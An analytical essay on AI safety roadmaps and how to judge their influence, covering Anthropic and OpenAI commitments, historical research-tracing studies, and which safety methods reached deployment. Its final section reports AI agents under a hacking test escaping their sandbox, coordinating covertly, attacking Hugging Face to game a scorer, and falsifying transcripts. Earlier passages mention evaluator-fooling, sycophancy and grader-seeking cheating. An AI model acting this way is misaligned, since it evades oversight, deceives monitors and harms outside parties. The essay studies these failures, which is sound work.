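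Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change any part of it, so everything depends on trusting the company. He also found the goals too modest, arguing that Anthropic could meet all of them and still be unprepared for AI that rapidly improves itself, which he considers the central danger. One goal that Anthropic added in October does concern the speed of AI development, but the goal is to propose policies, or explain why not, rather than to build a safeguard.

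In August, Mowshowitz admitted that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the Risk Reports, another part of the policy, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The roadmap updates contain smaller admissions of the same kind, about the missing physical controls and the reduced testing, which outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise. This candour makes the grades more believable, but it doesn't replace independent checks of them.

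Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, has proposed a test for a company's scaling policy. If another developer adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thought the safety concerns were nonsense, a good policy would still make the developer behave safely, or at least make any failure very visible. Bowman did not have the roadmap in mind, but it fails the first half of the test, since a hostile manager could set easy goals and retire the difficult ones. It does better on the second half, because anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

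The law is unlikely to add much pressure to meet roadmap dates. Anthropic handles its obligations under laws such as California's in separate documents, so missing a date would not obviously violate those laws.

### The goals still open

Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large, top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. Two of its open goals, automated attack investigations and central records of AI development, are due on 1 January. The broad security goal is due in July, which may be too late. Bowman avoided this problem in his personal checklist of what Anthropic needs to achieve by ordering it by model capability and leaving out dates, but this makes it harder to notice when the company is behind.

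The next deadline was 15 December 2026, for a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside AI companies. Anthropic meant to draw on its own recent experience. In October it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly. According to people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. METR's access might let it check some of the roadmap grades.

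As of 24 November, the latest update on the roadmap was from 19 October. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal for US legislation that covers the subjects of both new policy goals. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report of 2 December, lists five proposed rules. One would give evaluators the same access as employees, another would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, and a third would let the authorities block training or deployment if a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. InfoCom does not connect the proposal to the roadmap. The December goal also called for details of how to fund evaluators and protect their independence, so the November proposal may not meet it.

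InfoCom also reports that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to join them. This is the kind of investment GovAI had asked for, and a much bigger sacrifice than any of the completed goals seems to have required. It should help with the July security goal, but no goal on the roadmap had called for a delay.

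### Superalignment and other dated promises

OpenAI had set a far more ambitious goal in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that their team would try to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

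In May 2024, ten months into the four years, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received the promised 20%.

Unlike the roadmap, the Superalignment plan promised a quantity of resources. But OpenAI spread the 20% over four years without publishing a schedule, so outsiders could not tell in the first year whether the company was keeping its promise. The plan also had no dated intermediate goals. Anthropic's smaller goals at least give readers something to check every few months. If Anthropic adopted GovAI's suggestion of minimum staffing, it would have to publish the numbers regularly, or the promise could fail in the same way.

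Other developers have mostly tied safeguards to capabilities, as Anthropic's old policy did, and set dates mainly for publishing or implementing their frameworks. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to implement its first framework by early 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline, as TechCrunch reported that May, and published the framework in August. The deadline helped outsiders notice the delay but didn't prevent it. Amodei also set a more technical goal in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The public roadmap does not include that target.

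A company can also change its practice quickly without announcing a deadline long in advance. Less than two months after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI reported that it had introduced them. The July attack on Hugging Face probably sped up that work more than a published date would have.

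## Methods for tracing a product back to research

Anthropic's updates make it fairly easy to see which goals the company met, but not what it would have built without those goals. People who study weapons, medicines and software have the same problem. They usually start from a finished product and ask where each new idea in it came from. In the 1960s, two studies for the US government did this and reached opposite conclusions about how much products owe to basic research. A study of an AI safety roadmap could easily go wrong for the same reasons these two disagreed.

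### Project Hindsight

In 1965 the US Defense Department set out to learn how far its new weapons depended on recent research, and who had paid for that research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers went about it:

1. They took 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.
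2. They compared each system with its predecessor and listed the science and technology that only the newer one used.
3. They asked the engineers who had used each new idea where they got it, put the same question to that source, and continued until they reached the originator.
4. They recorded each "event", meaning a new idea and the first work to test it, along with who did the work, who paid and what the purpose was.

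The teams started from the weapons because researchers often do not know where others have used their work. They went back only to 1945 and had about three months for each system. They documented 710 events and thought a more exhaustive search would have found two to three times as many. Brown discusses 57 events for the LANCE missile alone in *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system*.

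Most of the useful research had a practical aim. For 61% of the events, the objective was to meet a specific system requirement. Sherwin, who oversaw the project, reported that only 0.3% came from undirected science, which would be about two of the 710. The Defense Department supplied about $10 billion (63%) of the $16 billion that the government and industry spent on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, but it directly or indirectly supported 95% of the research that its weapons used.

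The department took this as a reason to keep funding broad research programmes, since it could not rely on others to produce what it needed. That may be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because military research is more likely than other research to end up in weapons. The 95% is good evidence of who paid, but not of what would have happened if the department had spent less, since industry might have paid for some of the same work.

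About 41% of the events behind LANCE, and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II missile, happened after development of the missile had begun. Much of the research behind both missiles responded to problems that engineers met while building them. Roadmap authors could easily take credit for such work, because it would appear after their roadmap and on the same subjects, even if the engineers had never read it.

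Hindsight also failed to calculate the return on research spending, which was one of its goals. A typical weapon combined a hundred or more advances, none of which would have made much difference alone, and most of the advances went into several weapons. The investigators found no credible way to divide the benefit among the advances. Anyone who claims that a roadmap produced a certain percentage of an improvement in safety has to solve the same problem.

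### TRACES

Hindsight's early results alarmed supporters of basic research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of that research in the United States, commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable molecules).

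The investigators traced some of the events leading to the innovations back to the 1850s. They divided the events into "nonmission" research (done to gain knowledge without special regard for its use), mission-oriented research, and development. About 70% of the events were nonmission research, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites, for example, begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and includes work in telephone engineering, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Ferrites reached the market only in the early 1950s, when computers created a use for them.

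### Why the two studies disagree

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Products | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Last events | During development of the weapon | First introduction of the innovation |
| Share from research with no practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

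The usual explanation is that Hindsight did not look back far enough. TRACES allows a rough check, because it found that 70% of nonmission events had already happened 20 years before an innovation, compared with 38% of mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 of them nonmission. A 20-year limit would remove 49 nonmission events and leave 21. If it also removed 38% of the other 30 events, nonmission research would make up 53% of what remained. If it removed none of them, the share would be 41%. Some of the weapons were already in development by the mid-1950s, so Hindsight looked back nearer ten years for those, but even with a ten-year limit the nonmission share would be at least 26%.

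The time limit therefore matters, but it cannot explain most of the gap between 70% and 0.3%. The choice of products probably explains more. Hindsight mostly examined improved versions of existing products, and counted only what the predecessor lacked. If both versions of a radar depended on the same physics, Hindsight did not count that physics. TRACES examined products that were new when they appeared, so it counted the underlying science as well.

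The studies also used different categories. Hindsight classed the development of a new material as technology, while TRACES could class the same work as nonmission research if the chemist had no application in mind. The TRACES teams had a good deal of freedom in making that decision. Both studies counted events without weighting them, so the transistor could count the same as a minor improvement to a component.

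Each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for. This does not prove that either was biased, and their conclusions conflict less than their percentages do. Sherwin wrote that Hindsight did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. He thought such science mostly reached engineers as established theory, through textbooks, handbooks and university courses, and a search for recent events will miss that influence.

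Researchers studying a safety agenda would face the same choices. A ten-year study of new versions of existing models will favour agenda items that were close to use when the agenda appeared, and will probably miss theory that engineers learned as students.

Both studies covered only successful products, so the investigators could show that certain research was useful, but not how much similar research produced nothing useful. Judging a roadmap requires following every item on it forwards, including the failures, as the NRC does in its records of nuclear safety issues.

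### The Impact Project

ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, has tried to settle a similar argument about its own field. Software had changed enormously since the 1960s, but many people doubted that the many papers researchers had published had much to do with it. *The Impact Project* (Osterweil, Ghezzi and colleagues) describes a series of studies, each by a team of academics, industrial researchers and practitioners. The teams start from a widespread practice and trace it backwards, using publications, working systems and interviews. A historian of technology advised them, and ACM SIGSOFT wanted them to say how solid the evidence was for each conclusion.

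One team studied configuration management, the tools programmers use to keep track of different versions of their files. The team included the main designers of two major commercial systems, two academics, and three people who had worked in both industry and academia. At first the academics claimed almost every idea as their own and dismissed the products as "engineering common sense", while the designers said they had invented whatever they needed and used the same phrase about the research. They agreed only after going back to dated publications and actual systems. The team found that academic and industrial research had both contributed, mostly because designers regularly attended the research workshops and people moved between universities and companies. Many of the ideas had needed deep reworking before they succeeded in industry.

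Interviews can mislead investigators about where a product came from, even when everyone is honest, because people naturally remember their own part in a success best. If investigators ask a roadmap's writers and a company's engineers who deserves credit for a safeguard, they should expect the two groups to disagree.

Another team followed a single idea through several programming languages. An exception is an event, such as a missing file, that stops a program from continuing normally, and a handler is the code that deals with it. In PL/I, a language from the mid-1960s, the program set up its handlers while it was running, so nobody could check in advance that every exception had one. In 1975 John Goodenough recommended attaching each handler to the part of the code that might fail, and checking for missing handlers before the program ran. The team found his method of attaching handlers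 in these languages:

| Language | Date of the description cited | Years after 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| CLU (a research language) | 1979 | 4 |
| Ada | 1979 | 4 |
| C++ | 1993 | 18 |
| Java | 1996 | 21 |

The delay was therefore four years or about two decades, depending on which language counts as adoption. Part of the longer delay came from the wait for a new language rather than from resistance to the idea. Java did not exist in 1975, and designers can most easily change something this basic when they are designing a language from scratch. AI developers replace their models far more often, so a good method may get a chance to be adopted sooner.

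The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that Goodenough influenced all four languages. The team inferred influence from what researchers had published and in what order, and planned to add interviews with the designers. Without those interviews, the team could not rule out that the designers of a later language had copied an earlier one or found the same solution independently.

Osterweil and colleagues cite an estimate from Redwine and Riddle's *Software Technology Maturation* (1985) that software research may take as long as 20 years to visibly affect practice. Hindsight's figures are shorter. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to appear in a weapon's development, and Sherwin reported that even highly applied research often took five to ten years to be used in a large system. By any of these estimates, a lack of adoption three years after a roadmap appears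 is weak evidence of failure. But the roadmap's defenders could ask for more time indefinitely, so evaluators should decide in advance what ought to have happened by years three, five and ten.

### How to judge a roadmap

These studies suggest a five-part procedure. For example, suppose that a roadmap published in 2020 called for tools that find a dangerous kind of programming error, and someone wants to know whether the roadmap made a difference.

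**Judges should fix the claim in advance.** "The roadmap influenced the industry" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that by 2025 at least six of the ten largest software companies ran such a tool on every new program, and did so at least a year earlier than they would have without the roadmap. The judges should also define "such a tool" and choose the companies before looking at the results. Project Hindsight shows why the wording should be settled early. A draft of its conclusions described the contribution of recent undirected science as "very small". After officials at the NSF and the Office of Science and Technology raised concerns, the final version said that science had contributed most "when the effort was oriented". The two statements are compatible, but a reader would draw different lessons from them.

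Each kind of evidence is best collected separately. Routine use is much harder to measure than citations, so a combined score will mostly reflect the citations.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Researchers knew of the roadmap | Whether it changed their choice of question, or merely helped them to justify it |
| Grants | A funder paid for work on a listed item | Whether the work succeeded, or would have gone ahead on other money |
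| Prototypes | The method works in at least one setting | Whether it works at full scale at a price that builders will pay |
| Routine use | Builders have adopted the method | Whether the roadmap was the reason, or the product is any safer |

Even when companies routinely use a practice, they may benefit from it to very different degrees. Code inspection, in which programmers systematically read each other's work, is part of most industrial standards for software development. But Osterweil and colleagues report that its measured benefits vary widely, and that the companies with repeatable success tend to use well-defined reading techniques and measure the results.

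For each method, the judges need the dates of the first idea, the first working version, the decision to build it into a product and the start of routine use. If a company chose its tool in 2019, the 2020 roadmap cannot have caused that choice, though it might have helped the company finish adopting it. Documents from the time, such as budgets and design notes, are much better evidence than memories. The best evidence would be a budget request from 2021 that cites the roadmap as a reason for the spending.

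One method is to **look for rival causes**. In the example, the companies might have acted because of an expensive attack in 2021, a new law, pressure from customers, or faster computers that made the tools cheap to run. Each cause would leave different traces. If it was the attack, companies should have started soon after it, and those with the most to lose should have moved first. If it was faster computers, other demanding tools should have spread at about the same time. When two causes arrived together and left the same traces, as several did for semiconductors, it may be impossible to separate them.

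**One method is to compare the items a roadmap lists with similar items it leaves out.** If papers on the listed tools rose from 40 a year to 100 while papers on comparable unlisted tools rose from 40 to 80, the roadmap accounts for at most about 20 of the 60 additional papers, because the field was growing anyway. Routine use is harder to compare because the numbers are usually small. If companies adopted eight of 20 listed methods and six of 20 unlisted ones, the difference of two could easily be due to chance.

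A fair comparison is hard to find because roadmap writers choose items they already expect to matter. The best candidates are items that nearly made the list. Gekker and colleagues scored the AI security projects they rejected as well as the ones they chose, so in a few years someone could compare projects just above the cut with those just below it. The Alignment Project's unsuccessful finalists offer a similar comparison for grants. This kind of comparison isn't possible for a consensus document that has no record of rejected items.

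The roadmap may also affect the items it omits. If the roadmap draws researchers away from them, the comparison will exaggerate how much additional work it produced, but it will understate the benefit if a listed method helps with an unlisted problem. The judges can partly check for this by asking researchers who changed subject what they worked on before.

The whole procedure is labor-intensive. Hindsight took roughly 40 person-years, although tracing a few products could still teach researchers a good deal about one roadmap. The study would take less work if the roadmap's authors prepared for it when they published, by keeping their rejected items and asking a sample of companies what they already planned to build. Those plans are the closest thing to a record of what the companies would have built without the roadmap, and they are hard to reconstruct ten years later.

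## Which agenda items reached deployed AI systems

AI companies rarely publish the budgets and design notes that would show why they chose one safeguard over another. But most of the dates are public, so it is possible to trace seven agenda items and see which ones reached a product.

| Agenda item | First stated | Key experiment | First deployment | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 2016, under scalable oversight | 2017, games and simulated robots | January 2022 | Routine at large developers |
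| Training on written principles | On neither the 2014 nor the 2016 list | December 2022 | March 2023 | Routine at Anthropic, related method at OpenAI |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | 2021, under monitoring | January 2025, against determined attackers | August 2022 for a simple filter, May 2025 for Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Routine on public products, sometimes off in tests |
| Interpretability | 2016, in passing | 2023–2024 | September 2025, in a system card | Evidence in all recent Anthropic system cards |
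| Penalties for side effects | 2016 | 2018–2020, small games | None known | Research |
| Safe exploration | 2016 | 2019, simulated robots | None known for language models | Developers rely on sandboxes instead |
| Agent foundations and formal proof | 2014 | 2016, a theory of logical uncertainty | None known | Research |

"None known" leaves room for private use, since companies describe their training only in outline.

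### Learning from human feedback

Scalable oversight was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, which Paul Christiano and Greg Brockman summarised in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) published a partial answer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The system attempts a task. A person watches two short video clips of its attempts, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
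2. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score R, and assumes that people prefer clip A to clip B with probability e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). If A scores one point more than B, the model expects people to choose A about 73% of the time. If A leads by two points, it expects 88%.
3. The system uses reinforcement learning to get higher scores from the reward model, which produces new clips for people to compare.

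A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The method removed the need to write a reward formula, but the system could now exploit the judgement of the person watching.

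OpenAI's researchers moved from video clips to text in 2019 and 2020. In January 2022 the company made its InstructGPT models the default for developers who used its language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

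The case for crediting the agenda is stronger here than for any other item. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2016 paper and the 2017 experiments. Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. The work continued for more than four years before it led to a product, and a company interested only in revenue would have had little reason in 2017 to pay people to compare clips of simulated robots.

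But Christiano's interest in the problem may have led to both the agenda and the method. He had been writing since 2014 about systems that act on a person's approval, and might well have run the experiments even if nobody had published an agenda. Other researchers had also trained agents on human ratings and comparisons for years before 2016.

Commercial usefulness better explains why the method spread. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that human feedback made public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Competitors then had to catch up. Meta, which had written none of the early agendas, used the method for its Llama 2 models in July 2023.

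Side effects and safe exploration were on the same 2016 list as scalable oversight, with the same authors, publicity and starting date. If the agenda itself had persuaded companies to act, some should have adopted methods for those problems too. The method that spread was human feedback, which made chatbots follow instructions better. This is weak evidence that companies adopted it because it improved their products rather than because it was on the agenda, since the list had only five items and human feedback may also have worked better than the alternatives.

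Christiano has played down the method's commercial importance. In January 2023 he argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well for products at the time, and that the more valuable human feedback became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. He had a reason to argue this, since some people in the field blamed him for speeding up AI development. Later that year he was asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, whether he regretted inventing it. If he is right, the people behind the agenda probably made the method available sooner, but companies would be using something similar by now without them.

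The weakness seen with the robot hand in 2017 has also appeared in wide use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. Christiano now calls human feedback "extremely difficult to scale" and expects that it "will probably break down at some point".

### Written principles, classifiers and interpretability

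Human comparisons of model answers are slow and expensive to collect, and people have to read a lot of unpleasant text to make them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced much of this work with a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten answer. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace human judgements about harm. Anthropic trained Claude this way and released it in March 2023.

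The early agendas deserve only indirect credit, because none of them suggested a written constitution. But using one is a form of scalable oversight, and Amodei, who had helped define that problem, was running Anthropic by then. The company published a new constitution in January 2026, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #152*. Updates to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* confirm that the company still trains models on the constitution. In December 2024, OpenAI described a related method in which its reasoning models learn the text of the company's safety rules.

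AI safety agendas had less influence on the use of classifiers. Email providers and social networks had filtered content for years, and by August 2022 OpenAI offered developers a free filter for harmful text. The harder research question was how to stop people who try repeatedly to get past a filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing power use by about 24% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Some participants in a public challenge still got past them in February 2025. Anthropic activated its classifiers that May, which Karnofsky attributes to the company's own scaling policy. "Monitoring" was one of the four areas in the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks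 and colleagues, but the heading is so broad that it probably had little influence on that decision.

Interpretability reached practice even though Amodei and colleagues mentioned it only as a related question, outside their list of five problems. But Olah, one of the paper's two lead authors, made it his main subject. In 2023 and 2024 his team at Anthropic separated the activity inside language models into "features", patterns that correspond to things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Strengthening a feature changed what the model wrote, which suggested that the correspondence was not just a coincidence.

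Anthropic first used such interpretability techniques in a system card in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This result is useful when judging a model that behaves well in tests. Anthropic says that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence, so the practice is routine at one company. Gathering this evidence doesn't itself change the model customers receive, so the benefit to them depends on whether the company would change or delay a release because of the findings.

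### What stayed in research

Amodei and colleagues had already rejected the simplest penalty for side effects. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) tried a better one, which penalised an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer do anything that needs the vase, so it loses reward. This worked in small simulated worlds. Using it for an agent that edits files and sends email would require a suitable set of goals and an estimate of how every action affects each goal. Such an agent would also have to make many large changes that its user wants.

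Developers of such agents mostly limit what the agents can access instead of penalizing side effects. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore agenda lists ten principles for managing agents, compiled with advice from leading developers. The first is to give an agent no more access than it needs. Others include ways to interrupt the agent, but none is a penalty for side effects.

Safe exploration has had a similar outcome. Christiano and Brockman asked whether an agent could learn to move around "without ever falling off a ledge". In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) built simulated robots that had to reach a goal while keeping collisions below a limit. Language model agents also learn by trial and error, but their developers put them in a sandbox, where a catastrophic action should be impossible, rather than train them to explore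 cautiously. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested exploring in simulation, so companies did adopt one of its remedies, though a sandbox gives no protection if the agent escapes.

MIRI's agenda produced at least one substantial result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. No efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against those probabilities while risking only a limited amount, which is a demanding standard. But the procedure is far too slow for practical use. MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024.

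Some theoretical work continues at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano leads. Rob Wiblin, who introduced a transcript of Christiano's recent lectures, describes this work as a backup in case today's methods fail completely. Christiano puts the work's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face is a useful check on these verdicts, because the attack gave the company strong reason to use any method that was ready. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan with four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. In public, the company emphasised stricter sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control of model weights, more monitoring of the agents' reasoning, and alignment requirements throughout a model's life. Side-effect penalties and formal proofs were not among the measures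 it emphasised.

### How pretraining changed the problem

MIRI and Amodei's group wrote their agendas mostly with systems in mind that start training without any information about people. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, is an example. The designers of such a system have to express every goal they want it to pursue in the reward.

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in vast amounts of human text, much of which consists of people describing, defending and arguing about what they value. A developer can therefore ask a model to be "harmless" without first defining harm, and training on written principles depends on this. Pretraining, which companies adopted to make models more capable, made MIRI's question of how to specify beneficial goals formally much less urgent for these systems.

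Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, describes researchers who found this very reassuring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought existing strategies would be enough. He says models now understand human values "fairly innately", and Amodei has likewise written that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. Garriga-Alonso's optimism also depends on steady progress, because developers who release a series of slightly better models can learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

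Others think the hard part hasn't started. Leike, who now leads a safety research team at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt agree that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. In September, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Romanian news report *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* from Antena 3.

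One reason for the disagreement is that a model can understand a value without acting on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses two experiments that bear on this:

- In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. It then began to give dangerous and immoral advice on unrelated subjects. Some safety researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, speculated that this was good news. If one bad habit spreads so widely, a few good ones might spread too, presumably because pretraining has given the model a general idea of goodness.
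- In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. "Hacker Opus", as they called it, cheated on tests but still refused to help with a terrorist plot. The exception was that they could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

The second result suggests that bad training tasks don't necessarily destroy what a model has learned about right and wrong, but that the model may not act on it when a task appears to be graded. This matters because companies use huge numbers of automatically graded tasks to teach models skills such as coding. Pretraining seems to have made it much easier to tell a machine what people value, but it has done less to ensure that the machine acts on those values when something else earns more reward.

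### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2016 OpenAI published its best-known example of reward hacking, a program that played a boat-racing game. The program circled, collecting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI shows the boat again in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of how agents under test broke into another company's systems.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve secret text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them, usually ones with an impossible task, looked for a way to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software. They also found a way to reach the internet through that server.

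*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

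In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI also names attempts to look up solutions as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. The agents could already calculate the flags, but believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI describes the same belief and says this belief kept agents working on the attack for days after they had the right answer, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The belief was wrong. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' scores.

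Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. But the behavior was reward hacking on either account of the motive, and it resembles the last of the six causes on the 2016 list, in which a capable system tampers with whatever computes its reward.

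Two things made the behaviour more likely. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and weaknesses, and the training reinforced this. The test also included tasks that may have had no solution, and agents had no acceptable way to stop if their task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board.

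The company had also removed or ignored several things that might have stopped them:

- OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it had also disabled the monitoring that should catch an agent acting outside its sandbox.
- An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, during training. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert on 27 June did not stop the evaluation either.
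- In early July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The leaders who handled that response did not know how significant the earlier communication between agents was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Raji and Dobbe found a similar problem in the Uber crash, where a safety mechanism existed but people did not use it properly. OpenAI's monitoring did not lead it to investigate until 19 July, a week after the height of the attack.

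### Missing research or missing adoption?

The 2026 Singapore agenda says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and it calls for stronger incentives for developers to use them. It does not list the incidents or say which method would have prevented each one. It came out of a meeting in May, so it presumably does not refer to the Hugging Face attack. If the agenda is right, the main problem is that developers use existing methods too little.

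Stephen Casper, one of the agenda's lead writers, holds a stronger version of this view. In an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he discussed how poor governance had led to chatbots that flatter users and tools that undress people in photographs. He also said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. Most of the agenda's contributors probably would not go that far, since they call for research on alignment and control.

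Christiano was much less hopeful about existing methods in three lectures in Toronto in November. He called the available fixes "promising but partial" and said developers may need to slow down or stop. Wiblin's blunter summary was that none of the fixes can yet be counted on to work, and that models that lose reward for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Antena 3 reports that Christiano cited using weaker models to supervise stronger ones and monitoring a model's chain of thought as examples of methods that nobody has shown to be effective.

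Christiano leads a centre that works on an alternative to current methods, so he has some reason to emphasise their faults. But he also helped invent the most widely adopted of those methods and sits on the safety committee that oversees OpenAI's practices, so his doubts are harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the dangers Christiano describes are very close to what he might have described in 2016.

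The Singapore writers' claim seems largely correct for the July attack. OpenAI could have cut the server off from the internet after the May sighting, kept its monitoring on, or removed the tasks that no model had ever solved. None of these needed a new idea, and any of them might have prevented the attack or ended it early. The steps OpenAI has since taken, according to CyberScoop, were also possible in June. The company restricted network access, isolated risky projects and promised that staff will learn of certain problems within 30 minutes.

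But several details of the same incident support Christiano:

- Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unauthorised in their own reasoning, but they joined in anyway. Explaining the rules to them more clearly might not have helped.
- Agents discovered flaws that nobody had known about, both in OpenAI's own infrastructure and at Hugging Face. A sandbox that resists today's agents may not resist the next ones.
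- Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they checked. Monitors that rely on those records could miss what happened.
- OpenAI used what it had learned from the attack to improve its monitors before it searched the old training records. It is unclear how much the earlier version would have caught.

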